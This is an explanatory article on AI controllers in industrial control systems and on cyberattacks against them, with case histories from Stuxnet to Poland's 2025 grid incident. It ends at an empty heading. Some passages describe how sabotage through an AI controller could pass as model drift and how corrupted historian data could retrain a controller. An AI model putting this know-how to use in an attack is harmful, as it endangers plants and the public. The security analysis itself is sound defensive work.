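# Espionage and physical sabotage through AI that controls industrial systems

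## What is operational technology, and how much of it does AI control?

Operational technology (OT) is the hardware and software that monitors and controls physical equipment, such as waterworks pumps, power station turbines and chemical plant valves. Information technology (IT) handles data. The *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), also counts building automation, transport systems and door-access systems as OT. It attributes many of the differences between OT and IT to the direct effect of OT logic on the physical world.

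Early OT systems used specialised hardware and proprietary protocols and were isolated from other networks. Companies have since moved them onto standard computers and connected them to business systems and remote users. NIST notes that this leaves them far less isolated than before. These connections also make it easier to use AI, which needs readings from many sensors and often runs on computers outside the plant.

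Operators now use AI to predict breakdowns, recommend settings and, in some plants, run part of the process. An AI controller is an AI system whose output changes a physical process, either directly or by choosing the target values that conventional equipment maintains. Someone who subverts an AI controller may be able to secretly watch the process (espionage) or damage it (sabotage). The risk depends first on how many plants have AI controllers and what those controllers are allowed to do.

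### One measurement, once round the loop

In a water treatment plant, finished water collects in a tank called the clearwell before it goes out to the town. A sensor in the tank measures the water level and sends the reading to a programmable logic controller (PLC), an industrial computer that repeatedly reads sensors, runs its control program and sends commands to equipment. The PLC compares the reading with a setpoint, the target value. If the setpoint is three metres and the reading is 2.8, the PLC speeds up the pump that fills the tank, then slows it as the level approaches three metres. This cycle runs day and night, usually without human intervention.

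The standard rule for working out the correction is PID control, short for proportional-integral-derivative. With the error defined as setpoint minus measurement, it computes:

command to the pump = *a* × (error now) + *b* × (error accumulated so far) + *c* × (rate at which the error is changing)

Engineers tune *a*, *b* and *c* for each loop and call the rule's output the manipulated variable. Somebody still has to choose the setpoint. According to Yokogawa (2022), a Japanese maker of control systems, PID handles some conditions badly, including several disturbances at once and frequent setpoint changes, and operators end up working the valves by hand in those conditions.

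The level reading also appears on a screen in the control room through SCADA (supervisory control and data acquisition), the software operators use to watch and direct many controllers. From there, an operator can change the setpoint or stop the pump. A copy of the reading goes to the historian, the database that stores the plant's past measurements and events. Where the hazard justifies the cost, a plant also has a safety instrumented system, a separate system that brings the process to a safe state when a limit is crossed. Here it would stop the pump at a dangerous level, regardless of the PLC's commands. The worst outcome at a clearwell is an overflow, but in a gas plant the same kind of system may prevent an explosion.

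K-water, South Korea's state water company, has added AI to this loop. K-water's *AI Water Treatment Plant* describes how sensors measure the quantity and quality of the water, SCADA collects the readings, and an AI trained on about three years of data computes "optimal control values" and operates equipment, for instance by turning pumps on or off. In *K-water AI·DT Water Treatment Plant*, K-water presenter Shin (2025) adds that the models run every one to five minutes and that, for the clearwell, they predict the water level and the opening of the inlet valve.

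In chemical dosing, the AI replaces the operator's judgement but not the sensors or dosing equipment. A K-water operator used to test the raw water in the plant's laboratory, compare the result with a reference table and set the dose of coagulant, the chemical that makes dirt clump together and sink. Responding to a sudden change in the river took more than 30 minutes. The new software sorts the incoming water into one of ten types by its temperature, acidity, cloudiness and electrical conductivity, predicts the dose with a regression model and applies it.

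### Where AI sits in a plant

Engineers usually describe the layers of an industrial site with the Purdue model, which numbers them from the equipment upward. In December 2025, nine security agencies from seven countries, led by the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the Australian Signals Directorate's Australian Cyber Security Centre (ASD's ACSC), published *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*, which maps uses of AI onto these layers. The table condenses the document's examples.

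| Level | What sits there | Examples of AI use |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Sensors, valves, pumps and other field devices | Source of data for training models and for identifying deviations |
| 1 | PLCs and other local controllers | Small pre-trained models for local anomaly detection, load balancing and maintaining a known safe state |
| 2 | SCADA, distributed control systems, operators' screens | Predictive models that detect early signs of equipment trouble and alert operators |
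| 3 | Historians, site-wide production software | Prediction of maintenance needs; recommendations to operators |
| 4 and 5 | Business and corporate networks | Language models and AI agents for business workflows; joint analysis of OT and IT data for threats and anomalies |

A distributed control system does for a single large plant roughly what SCADA does for scattered sites. Machine-learning models, mostly predictive ones, typically work at levels 0 to 3. Large language models, the technology behind chatbots, typically work at levels 4 and 5, possibly on data exported from the plant. AI agents, which use software tools to pursue a goal over many steps, also typically work at levels 4 and 5. One reason for the split is that language models can invent plausible but false answers, and CISA and ASD's ACSC write that these models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions"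 in OT.

The agencies offer these as examples of "established and potential" uses, so the table does not measure adoption. Nearly every entry concerns prediction or detection, and only the one at level 1 comes close to control. The agencies also distinguish passive AI, whose recommendations go through a plant's normal procedure for approving changes, from active AI, which directly influences control. They advise operators to limit active AI where no human is in the loop. A system's Purdue level alone does not show which kind it is, because software on a business network or in a distant data centre can command a pump if someone has built the connection.

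### Three degrees of authority

A more useful measure is how much the AI can do before a person or another machine has to agree. Yokogawa sorts its own AI products this way into three levels, and there are documented cases of each. At the lowest level, the AI proposes a setpoint and an operator decides whether to use it. At the next, the AI enters the setpoint itself and the PID loop works towards it. At the highest, the AI replaces the PID formula and sets the manipulated variable, such as the opening of a valve.

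The best-known case of AI advising the operators of an industrial system is the cooling of Google's data centres. *DeepMind AI Reduces Google Data Centre Cooling Bill by 40%* (Evans and Gao, 2016) describes how the AI laboratory DeepMind and Google's own engineers trained neural networks on stored readings from thousands of sensors, including temperatures, pump speeds and setpoints, to predict the ratio of a site's total energy use to the energy its computers use. Other networks predicted temperature and pressure over the next hour, to check that a recommendation would not push the site past its operating limits. In a test on a live data centre, cooling energy fell by 40 percent. People vetted the recommendations and carried them out.

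Two years later, data-centre staff no longer had to implement the AI's advice themselves. *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) reports that they had complained that doing so took too much effort and supervision, and had asked for the same savings without the manual work. The new cloud-based system took a snapshot of the sensors every five minutes, predicted the effect of possible actions and sent its choice back to the site. MIT Technology Review's *Google just gave control over data center cooling to an AI* (2018) described the algorithm as managing the cooling "all by itself".

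That phrase omits several safeguards. The system dropped any action it had low confidence in and checked the rest against constraints the operators had written. The local control system then checked the instruction against its own constraints before acting on it. If the AI broke a limit, control passed automatically to a neutral state, and staff could switch back to conventional rules at any time. Google also confined the AI to a narrower operating range than it might have used, accepting smaller savings. Efficiency improved by 12 percent at launch and by about 30 percent after nine months. These figures come from several sites and a different measure, so they do not show that the AI did worse in control than as an adviser.

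The 2018 system is hard to classify. Gamble and Gao write only of "actions", which could mean setpoints as well as direct commands to fans and pumps. Reviewers also disagree about the method. *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning Methods for Modern Power Systems* (2024) lists it as reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error which actions earn the highest score. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) does not count it as reinforcement learning without a public primary source, because a predictive model that ranks possible actions would fit the description equally well.

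There is firmer evidence for AI that chooses setpoints. *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (2022) reports live experiments that DeepMind and Google ran with Trane Technologies, a building-management provider. Energy use fell by about 9 percent at a university chiller plant and 13 percent at a mixed-use commercial building. The AI gave setpoints to the existing controllers, and it handed control back to the building's ordinary operating sequence when it could find no safe action. The experimenters set limits on the AI's actions, such as a permitted range for a setpoint, and on future sensor readings. The AI could always keep its actions within the limits, but it could only predict whether the sensor readings would stay within theirs. Some plants already used software to choose setpoints before machine learning arrived, through advanced process control, which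 uses a mathematical model of the plant to feed target values to PID loops.

The clearest case of an AI commanding equipment comes from a chemical plant in Japan, then owned by JSR and now by ENEOS Materials. A reinforcement-learning program ran a distillation column there for 840 hours, from 17 January to 21 February 2022. The column separates two substances with similar boiling points. The program had to keep the liquid at the right level and the product within specification while using as much waste heat as possible, and the weather could quickly upset this balance. PID and advanced process control had both failed at this, so operators had been working the valves by hand.

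Yokogawa, which built the system, trained it on a simulator made from the plant's design information, then compared its behaviour with past operating data and live data. During the test, the plant's interlocks, which block an operation until certain conditions hold, stayed active, and staff had a plan for an AI malfunction. A later account, Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant*, reports that the AI took over only two valves, which operators had been adjusting about every 15 minutes. For six months before that, it only made recommendations, which operators reviewed and typed in themselves. Once in control, it worked within rule-based limits, and operators could stop it. Yokogawa called the test a world first, based on its own survey.

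### How far control has spread

The ENEOS column is also the longest-running of these cases. Yokogawa (2023) announced that the plant had formally adopted the system after almost a year of tests, in which steam use and the related carbon dioxide emissions fell by 40 percent compared with manual control. By 2026 it had been in routine use for more than four years without problems related to the model, according to an ENEOS manager quoted in Control Global. Yokogawa sponsored that coverage, but the account comes from the customer and is consistent with the earlier announcements. The case still covers only one column, and ENEOS deliberately kept PID on the loops where it already worked well.

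A larger installation followed in Saudi Arabia. Yokogawa (2025) reported that several coordinated AI agents now directly control acid gas removal, the stage that strips corrosive gases from natural gas, at Aramco's Fadhili plant. The agents are reinforcement-learning programs of the same family as the one in Japan, not language models. The engineers extended control in three phases and connected the agents to the plant's existing control system to keep its safety functions. In early results, the process used 10 to 15 percent less steam and amine (the solvent that absorbs the gases) and around 5 percent less power. Yokogawa, which sells the system, published these figures while the detailed evaluation was still under way.

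Water treatment has the widest rollout. K-water has converted 43 large plants since a pilot began at Hwaseong in 2020, and Shin describes autonomous control of all eight treatment processes, from intake to ozone dosing. But Asia Today's *사람 경험 대신 축적 데이터…‘AI 정수장’ 물관리 판 바꾼다*, a Korean newspaper report of May 2026, puts the plants at Level 1 of three on K-water's own scale. At this level, called "initial" autonomy, the AI works alongside staff on site. The report gives the 2030 target as full autonomy in one sentence and Level 2 in another, and dates completion of the 43 plants to 2025. Segye Ilbo's *한국형 ‘AI 정수장’ 국제표준 초읽기* gives full autonomy by 2030 and dates completion to 2024.

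Staffing at Hwaseong fits the cautious reading. A summary of presentations by the Tokyo Metropolitan Government describes human involvement in the dosing calculation as minimal, but lists 25 employees at the plant, working in teams of four. The AI's authority also varies within the plant. K-water writes that its energy-management system "suggests" operating plans, while the dosing system acts. The 43 conversions cost 48.1 billion won (about $35 million), and Asia Today puts the savings at 9.4 billion won in 2024 and 11 billion in 2025. These are all the operator's figures, but they describe plants in service and explain why other utilities are interested.

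Most of the other news from the water industry concerns intentions:

- In April 2026 K-water signed a contract to install its system at a plant in Ho Chi Minh City that supplies about 380,000 households. The Korea Herald's *K-water brings AI water management tech to Vietnam* calls it the first overseas application, to be built in phases.
- Busan Metropolitan City planned to start building AI infrastructure at one plant in the second half of 2026 and to finish in 2029.
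- A Korean research institute demonstrated autonomous treatment control in December 2025, as The Asia Business Daily's *Maintaining Tap Water Quality with Fewer Chemicals* reported. That was a demonstration and not a rollout.
- Austin, Texas, signed a memorandum with K-water in October 2026. The Korea Times' *K-water signs MOU with Austin to share AI water management technology* (2026) mentions joint seminars and proof-of-concept projects, with no installation so far.
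- The telecoms company KT signed another with K-water in November, on "physical AI" for water management, according to Edaily's *KT, 수자원공사와 ‘물관리 피지컬 AI’ 구축 맞손* (2026).

AI control of commercial cooling has spread less than early publicity suggested. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* describes the evidence from the Trane sites as "two live field experiments rather than a broad durable rollout". *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning Methods for Modern Power Systems* adds a few more cases, including a 15,000-square-metre commercial building in Northern Europe where reinforcement-learning agents began controlling the heating and ventilation in 2020.

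This evidence is not enough to estimate what percentage of industry as a whole uses AI control. It consists of operators and vendors describing their own projects, and it does not count the plants that abandoned AI control or never tried it. Opinion surveys do not provide this figure either. In a 2021 Yokogawa survey of 534 decision-makers at 390 manufacturers, 42 percent expected AI in process optimisation to have a significant impact on industrial autonomy within three years, but that forecast is weak evidence of what they later installed. The available accounts do indicate that AI controls real equipment in at least two chemical and gas facilities and across one national water company, usually over a limited part of the process and with conventional controls still in place.

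No language model is documented as part of any of these control loops. The K-water models are older, simpler kinds, such as random forests, which average the predictions of many decision trees, and the Japanese and Saudi systems learned their task in simulators. CISA and ASD's ACSC say that language models and the agents built on them typically run on business networks, which leaves room for exceptions. Vendors may also shift this boundary. Some OT devices already come with built-in AI that may need an internet connection to work, and the agencies expect vendors to release "intelligent devices" whose AI can engineer and modify control.

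## How does an attack on a control system differ from a data breach?

Suppose a water company lets its engineers log in from home, and someone steals one engineer's password. The account gives access to the billing system, the folder of PLC programs and the SCADA screen for the clearwell. A company that keeps its office and plant networks separate should have no such account, but this example uses one to compare three intruders who start with the same access and differ only in what they do next.

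One intruder copies the customer database of names, addresses and bank details. This is a data breach in the everyday sense, because an outsider obtains records that the company had a duty to keep private. Another intruder copies the control programs, which is also data theft, but these data describe how the plant works. A third intruder copies nothing and raises the clearwell's setpoint above the safe level, so the PLC speeds up the pump.

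| | Customer database copied | Control programs copied | Setpoint changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the company loses | Privacy of its records | Secrecy of the plant's design | Control of the water level |
| When harm comes | When someone misuses the records | If someone uses the programs to plan an attack | When the tank overflows |
| What the company can undo | It can replace passwords, but cannot recall the copy | It can rewrite the programs, but cannot recall the copy | It can correct the setpoint, but not the flood damage |
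| First task | Close the account and find out what the intruder took | The same, and check the programs for changes | Bring the water level under control |

Of the three, the setpoint change alters the least on the computer, replacing only one number, but it is dangerous because a pump acts on that number.

### Priorities, speed and repair

Security specialists usually aim to protect confidentiality (outsiders cannot read the data), integrity (nobody can improperly change the data) and availability (the system works when people need it). NIST puts the confidentiality and integrity of data first for IT, but for OT it puts human safety first and the process second, and it rejects any security measure that impairs safety. For example, an office system can lock out a user who repeatedly types the wrong password, but the same rule in a control room could keep an operator from stopping a pump in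 an emergency.

Industrial plants also hold confidential information, and NIST lists the loss of intellectual property among the concerns for operational technology (OT). But a water company would rather leak a month of water-level readings than flood its pump hall.

An attack on a control system can also cause harm much sooner than a data breach. Control loops repeat at intervals of milliseconds to minutes, so a PLC may respond to a false setpoint almost at once. How quickly harm follows depends on the physical process. A large tank fills slowly, while pressure in a gas line can rise quickly. Stolen bank details hurt a customer only when someone misuses them, which may give the company time to warn people. Copied control programs do no harm by themselves, but they can stay useful to an attacker for years. NIST puts the typical life of OT components at 10 to 15 years, compared with three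 to five for IT, so a stolen program may still describe working equipment a decade later.

Backups can't undo the theft or the flood. The company still has its customer database, but restoring a backup wouldn't remove the thief's copy. An engineer who discovers the false setpoint can correct it in seconds, but if the tank has already overflowed and ruined a motor, the company has to replace the motor.

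### Why a plant cannot always switch off or patch

An IT team that finds an intruder can often disconnect the affected server, install a security update and restart. In OT, even a restart may be unacceptable, because many processes run continuously and interrupting them can halt production. NIST notes that owners often have to plan outages days or weeks ahead. Both the vendor and the plant need to test an update before it is installed, and the system may need revalidation afterwards. Some plants also run old operating systems that their makers no longer update.

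Operators can't always add security software either. A controller may lack the memory for it, and some vendors withdraw support from customers who install other companies' products without approval. Older equipment may also have no error logs or password protection, which leaves investigators with little evidence of who changed a setpoint.

The water company therefore has to decide whether the town is safer with the plant running or stopped. If staff can still trust the level readings, it could keep the pumps going under manual control while it shuts the intruder out. It could also switch to spare components, which some plants run in parallel. Official advice on such decisions is still changing. NIST's draft guide for manufacturers, *Responding to and Recovering from a Cyber Attack*, was open for comment until 8 July 2026. In January, NIST also began revising its general OT guide with a *Pre-Draft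 Call for Comments* (2026).

### What an AI controller adds

If an AI controller chooses the clearwell's setpoint, an intruder who can influence the AI no longer needs an engineer's account, because the AI already has permission to change the setpoint. A change under an engineer's name at three in the morning might stand out in the log, but the same change by the AI would look routine, because a system like K-water's runs hundreds of times a day. CISA and ASD's ACSC advise plants to log an AI's decisions under a separate identity from those of people and other machines. Such a log shows that the AI made a change, but not why it did.

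The reason for a command is harder to find with an AI model than with a PID loop, where an engineer can recompute the command from the formula. An engineer can often rerun the AI model on the logged readings too, and a mismatch would suggest that someone had altered the command on its way to the pump. A match would not rule out an attack, because the readings may be false or someone may have tampered with the model itself. Inspecting the thousands of numbers inside a large model would not explain its choices either. The agencies warn that this opacity complicates audits and lengthens recovery, and they consider it an open question whether current tools for explaining AI decisions are adequate for OT.

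Sabotage through an AI can also look like an ordinary fault. Models become less accurate when conditions in the plant no longer resemble their training data, for example after a change in the production process. Engineers call this model drift. If the water company's AI starts to keep the water level in the tank slightly too high, staff may reasonably blame drift and retrain the model while the intruder keeps access.

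That scenario is an inference from how such models fail. It doesn't require AI, since a patient intruder could also make an ordinary setpoint change look like an operator's mistake. AI adds another innocent explanation, a model error, which staff expect to see. Staff can also mistake a model error for an attack and stop a healthy plant. The agencies already list needless downtime from false AI alarms as a risk.

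The agencies caution that when an AI directly influences control, trouble can escalate before operators notice it. Operators who have relied on the AI for years may also have lost the skill to take over and run the equipment by hand.

An AI controller makes the response easier in one respect, because staff can disconnect it and keep the plant running if conventional controls still work underneath. CISA and ASD's ACSC recommend this kind of fallback, but how well it works depends on the plant. At the ENEOS distillation column, operators would have to go back to adjusting valves by hand. Restoring the AI takes longer than disconnecting it, because the company first needs copies of the model and the data behind it that it knows are clean.

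### Colonial Pipeline: an IT attack that stopped the fuel

Two well-known attacks do not fit a neat division between stolen data and disrupted machinery. Both hit IT systems, and both stopped production.

Colonial Pipeline carries nearly half the fuel the US East Coast uses. In May 2021 a criminal group called DarkSide encrypted the company's IT systems and demanded money for the key. Joseph Blount, Colonial's chief executive, told a House committee that an employee found the ransom note just before 5:00 a.m. on 7 May (Blount, 2021, *Testimony of Joseph Blount*). A supervisor in the control centre ordered operations to halt. Staff began the shutdown at about 5:55, and by 6:10 they had confirmed that all 5,500 miles of pipeline had stopped.

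The attackers got in much as the intruders at the imaginary water company did. They logged in through an old remote-access account that Colonial no longer intended to use. Blount told senators that the account required only a password, with no second check such as a code sent by text message (Carrier Management, 2021). A month after the attack, investigators still did not know how the group had obtained the login.

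Colonial stopped the pipeline to keep the malware from spreading to its OT network, if it had not already done so. Blount said the company did not yet know where the attack had started or how far it had gone. Within hours, staff were running some local lines by hand. They could not monitor the pipeline through their OT systems, so they collected readings in person and drove more than 29,000 miles to inspect the line. Colonial began returning all its pipelines to service on the evening of 12 May, five and a half days after the shutdown.

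Colonial stopped the pipeline out of caution, but that probably doesn't explain the whole length of the outage. In the U.S. Senate's *Senate Hearing 117-429*, Blount said that Colonial spent the first week restoring the IT systems it needed to restart the pipeline safely. The day after the attack, Colonial paid a ransom of 75 bitcoin, worth about $4.4 million, and the Justice Department later recovered 63.7 of them. The decryption key it received worked imperfectly. Seven finance systems were only coming back a month later, long after fuel was flowing again.

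Blount was defending his company's decisions, and the investigation was still under way when he testified. Even so, his account shows how an attack on office computers can have public effects like those of sabotage. Drivers panic-bought fuel, prices rose and many filling stations ran out.

### Jaguar Land Rover: five weeks without production

The British carmaker Jaguar Land Rover (JLR) was out of action for much longer. In its *Statement on Cyber Incident* (2025), dated 2 September, JLR announced that it had shut down its own systems to limit the effect of an attack. Production was "severely disrupted", but JLR had no evidence at that stage that anyone had stolen customer data. In a statement with the same title dated 25 September, JLR said it was restoring invoicing, supplier payments and its spare parts centre. These are business systems, but a car factory cannot run for long without parts,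 or without suppliers who expect payment.

Production at Jaguar Land Rover (JLR) stopped on 1 September, according to MCAC's *Jaguar Land Rover hack is costliest cyber attack in UK history* (2025), a bulletin from a Maryland state agency. A phased restart began on 8 October (JLR, 2025), and production returned to normal in mid-November (JLR, 2026). The factories were therefore idle for just over five weeks and recovered fully nearly eleven weeks after the shutdown.

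The direct costs of the attack are fairly clear. JLR recorded £196 million in the quarter to September and £64 million in the next, for a total of £260 million. Car Dealer Magazine understood the £196 million to include consultants' fees but not lost sales. JLR also secured £3.5 billion in additional credit and quickly launched a £500 million scheme to get cash to its suppliers sooner.

The total loss is harder to establish. JLR (2026) reported a profit of £14 million before tax and exceptional items for the year to March 2026, down from £2.5 billion the year before. The company also blamed US tariffs, competition in China and the planned end of older Jaguar models, so the fall in profit does not measure the damage from the attack. The finance chief wrote in JLR's *Annual Report 2026* (2026) that the company later recovered part of the loss because dealers had sold from stock and the order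 book had grown during the stoppage.

The most widely quoted estimate of the attack's cost is £1.9 billion for the UK economy as a whole. Computer Weekly's *Jaguar Land Rover attack to cost UK £1.9bn, say cyber monitors* attributes it to the Cyber Monitoring Centre, a non-profit that rates cyber incidents. The centre also counted more than 5,000 other affected organisations. It made the estimate while JLR was still recovering and, as MCAC reported, did not expect a full recovery until January 2026. Production was back to normal about six weeks before that, so the estimate may be somewhat high, although JLR needed more time to ship the cars to distant markets.

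### Where the line holds and where it blurs

Colonial and JLR both stopped their own machinery, so they controlled how it stopped. Colonial's staff shut the pipeline down in an orderly way in about 15 minutes. A saboteur inside the control system could have chosen the time and method most likely to cause damage. Blount mentioned no damage to the pipeline from the attack, and JLR used the idle time to develop and test its electric models, which suggests that its sites were usable. To recover, the companies had to restore computers and restart equipment that still worked.

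The distinction holds for physical danger. Someone who changes a setpoint or a control program can put the process into a state that no operator chose, whereas copying a file or encrypting an office server does not open a valve. An industry engineer quoted in ITPro's *'An evolution in threat actor capabilities'* similarly says that a compromised business system can expose data, while a compromised PLC can interfere with the process itself.

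The distinction does not reliably predict an attack's cost or the length of an outage. An attack on IT led to five weeks of lost car production, while a false setpoint that an operator notices in time may cost almost nothing. A company that checks only whether intruders can reach its controllers will therefore underestimate how easily they can stop production.

A data breach can also lead to sabotage, because attackers can use stolen engineering data to prepare it. CISA and ASD's ACSC write that network diagrams, logic diagrams and safety information have "enduring value" and are highly valuable to attackers. They add that gathering a plant's operating data in one place, as AI training often requires, could help an intruder plan more precise damage. A single break-in can also serve both espionage and sabotage. The US agency warning reported by ITPro lists equipment damage and the exposure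 of sensitive data among the possible results of an attack on a poorly protected PLC.

A company that discovers that someone has copied its control program cannot tell from the theft whether the thief wanted trade secrets or a plan of attack, so it has to prepare for both. It can close the stolen account and change every password in the files, but it cannot quickly replace the pumps and controllers the files describe.

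An AI controller makes the distinction even harder to apply. In a conventional plant, someone who alters old readings in the historian falsifies a record but doesn't change how the pump runs. If an AI learns from those records, as K-water's did, someone who corrupts them may change how the pump runs months later without ever logging in to the control system.

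## Why have attacks that damage equipment been rare?

To flood the water company's pump hall, a real intruder would have to find out which number to change and how high is too high, which the example assumed they already knew. They may also run into an alarm, an operator who stops the pump by hand, or a safety instrumented system. An intruder who knows none of this is more likely to confuse the control room staff for an hour than to cause a flood.

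Specialists therefore divide an industrial attack into two stages. The best-known version is the ICS (industrial control system) Cyber Kill Chain, which Michael Assante and Robert Lee published in 2015. In Stage 1, intruders get into the network and explore it, much as in any other break-in. In Stage 2, they work out how the industrial process can go wrong, build and test a way to make that happen, and carry it out. Stage 1 skills carry over from one company to the next because most companies run similar office software. Intruders often have to start Stage 2 afresh at each plant, since someone who can wreck a distillation column may not know how to harm a clearwell.

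Internet traffic gives a rough idea of how rarely outsiders try to change values on industrial devices. Help Net Security's *What stops attackers wrecking industrial plants is knowing how* reports that between September and November 2025, the network security company Cato Networks logged more than 235,000 automated requests to read values from such devices, aimed at 14,426 addresses in 70 countries. The attempts to write new values all came from one machine. Much of the reading was probably indiscriminate scanning, so the figures do not show that thousands of would-be saboteurs gave up at Stage 2.

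### What earlier attackers had to know

The oldest known case, the malware fast16, targeted engineering simulations rather than equipment. The security company SentinelOne identified it in 2026, and its core components date from 2005. It spread through Windows networks and, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Identify Fast16 Sabotage Malware That Pre-Dates Stuxnet*, altered other programs as the computer read them from disk. The altered simulations gave wrong answers with no sign of an error.

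The security company Symantec found three mechanisms in fast16 for corrupting calculations. One worked only in simulations of explosion and compression, at densities that uranium or plutonium reaches inside a nuclear weapon. Another affected a calculation that engineers use only for high explosives. Whoever wrote fast16 therefore needed to understand weapons design well enough to choose which calculations to corrupt. Nobody has documented a physical result, such as a failed test.

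Iran is the suspected target of Fast16, and SecurityWeek's *Pre-Stuxnet Sabotage Malware 'Fast16' Linked to US-Iran Cyber Tensions* reports evidence that the United States may have developed it. Both the target and the developer are inferred. According to Reversemode (2026), a security research site, it is plausible that Iran relied on simulation software of this kind around 2005, when it was probably working on the centrifuges that Stuxnet later attacked.

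Stuxnet applied similar expertise to a working plant. Researchers discovered it in 2010, and apd.cat's *Fast16, the possible precursor of Stuxnet that already manipulated calculations in 2005* (2026) describes it as malware for Siemens control systems, generally thought to target Iran's nuclear programme. Enrichment centrifuges spin uranium gas at very high speed and tolerate little deviation. Stuxnet changed their speed while showing operators normal readings it had recorded earlier. Its developers had to know how the plant had arranged its centrifuges, what equipment drove them and which speeds would wear them out without revealing the sabotage. The sabotage caused a series of failures across the centrifuge fleet, according to The Korea Times' *Caught cold* (2026). Outside analysts have estimated the loss at about 1,000 machines.

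The attackers who cut power in parts of Ukraine in December 2015 needed less engineering. They took over operators' workstations at three regional electricity distributors and opened circuit breakers from the screens, which already showed what each breaker did. ASIS International's *PM Confirms Poland Stopped Major Cyberattack Targeting its Energy Grid* reports that the outage affected 250,000 people. Staff restored power within hours by closing the breakers manually.

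In December 2016, malware at a transmission substation near Kyiv sent the switching commands itself, so its developers had to know the protocols that grid equipment uses. The outage lasted about an hour. The industrial security company Dragos later argued that the attackers had also tried to disable protective relays, the devices that disconnect a line before a fault can damage it. Restoring power without the relays could have put equipment at risk, but the attempt to disable them failed.

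The Triton malware, which investigators found at a Saudi petrochemical plant in 2017, targeted the safety instrumented system. The attackers had studied one make of safety controller closely enough to write new instructions into it. If they had succeeded, the plant could have run past its limits with no automatic protection. But a fault in their work triggered the controllers' own checks, which shut the plant down safely.

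Of these attacks, only Stuxnet demonstrably wrecked industrial machinery. The attacks in Ukraine and Saudi Arabia caused stoppages, which are much easier to bring about. Opening a breaker is enough to cause one, and a plant's protections often stop the process when an attacker makes a mistake.

### Stopping a turbine in Poland

The attackers who struck Poland's energy sector on 29 December 2025 had extensive access and used it mainly to switch equipment off. According to the *Energy Sector Incident Report* by CERT Polska, the national incident response team, they disabled control and communication devices at 30 or more wind and solar farms during frost and snowstorms, leaving some of the devices unable to start. Grid operators lost remote control of the farms, but the farms kept generating electricity. CERT Polska calculated that the Polish grid would have remained stable even if all 30 had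 stopped.

The same day, intruders tried to wipe the computers of a combined heat and power plant that serves almost half a million customers. Suspicious activity there went back to March, and the intruders had copied sensitive information about the plant's operations. Security software blocked the wiping program after it had started on more than 100 machines.

A smaller plant, which heats the homes of about 50,000 people, fared worse. CERT Polska's *Follow-Up Analysis of the 29 December 2025 Energy Sector Incident* traces the attackers' route from a wind farm, through a private mobile network that the grid operator managed, into the plant's OT network. They explored it for a week, then stopped several PLCs and locked them with a password, which halted a steam turbine and the system that prepares process water. Staff reset the controllers and reloaded their programs from backups while the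 attackers were still in the network, and customers did not lose heat or electricity.

To do this, the attackers had to learn which controllers mattered, but they did not need to know how a steam turbine fails, because stopping a controller halts the process whatever the machine. They also tried and failed to reach some of the plant's motor drives, most likely because they had not found out how those drives were set up. CERT Polska nevertheless says the attacks were meant only to destroy. It blames a group with links to Russia's security service, the FSB. The Hacker News (2026) reported that two security companies, Dragos and ESET, attributed the activity to a different group with moderate confidence.

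### Ruined compressors and an unfinished weapon

In May 2026, refrigeration engineers went to an Israeli food plant where the cold rooms and freezers were warming up. They expected a mechanical fault but found that someone had reprogrammed the controllers. Cooling Post's *Cyber attacker targets refrigeration plant* bases its account on information from Profero, the security firm that handled the response.

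The plant had two carbon dioxide refrigeration systems. On the older one, the intruder changed only setpoints, alarms and protective limits, and the engineers repaired it that night. On the newer one, the intruder also erased the controller's configuration, forced open valves that normally hold the gas under pressure, and changed the login, which locked out the people who could have stopped the damage. Liquid carbon dioxide flooded the compressors and destroyed three of them. Repairs took most of a week, partly because the replacement compressors did not match the originals.

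The intruder used the same functions that a refrigeration engineer uses and understood their effects as an engineer would. No malware ran on the controllers. Profero blames Cyber Isnaad Front, an online persona that it considers a cover for the Iranian state.

ZionSiphon is malware aimed at Israeli water treatment and desalination plants. The Hacker News (2026) dates the first sighting to 29 June 2025, days after a twelve-day war between Israel and Iran. The security company Darktrace, which analysed the malware, believes a working version could have raised chlorine levels and water pressure enough to cause damage. DomainTools' *Threat Intelligence Report* found many water engineering terms in the code, including terms for reverse osmosis, chlorine dosing and salinity control.

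Despite its vocabulary, ZionSiphon was not a working attack. The function that should have raised the chlorine only added a block of text to a configuration file, and the code for communicating with industrial equipment was incomplete. It would have deleted itself before running either, because of a mistake in its check for Israeli networks.

Help Net Security overstates the role of process knowledge when it treats it as "the whole distance" between the two cases. The mistake that stopped ZionSiphon was a basic programming error that even a desalination expert could have made. It is also unclear how serious the attempt was. The full title of the DomainTools report raises the possibility of a psychological operation, and SecurityWeek's *ZionSiphon Malware Targets ICS in Water Facilities* mentions a hidden political message about poisoning the population. The unfinished chlorine function is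 better evidence that process knowledge matters. ZionSiphon includes a component that spreads it by USB stick, which any malware might need, but lacks the part needed to control a water plant.

### Seven hundred supermarkets

A much larger attack in the autumn of 2026 required very little engineering. On the night of 11 October, intruders changed the defrost settings of refrigeration controllers at about 700 French retail sites. CERT-FR's *Activités cyber offensives menées par des acteurs iraniens liés au CGRI* (2026), a French government report, lists heavy food losses and at least 15 fires. Simultaneous attacks on small hydroelectric plants had moderate effects. On 2 November, refrigerators and freezers warmed up at supermarkets in seven more countries.

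The head of France's cybersecurity agency blamed the supermarket fridge hacks on weak passwords and equipment connected directly to the internet. The Korea Times' *European supermarket fridges got hacked. Again. Here's what to know* (2026) also cites outdated software and reports that experts saw no evidence that AI was involved. The intruders needed no expertise to know that food spoils when it gets warm, and because many shops use the same few controllers, they could repeat one simple change hundreds of times. The barrier at Stage 2 is therefore high for a centrifuge or a chemical plant but can be almost absent for mass-produced equipment with an obvious way to fail.

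Plenty of equipment is exposed to the internet. In ITPro's *A freezer should never accept an instruction to heat to 50°C*, the security company Forescout reports finding 12,976 exposed refrigeration services across 99 countries.

### What the count of 57 includes

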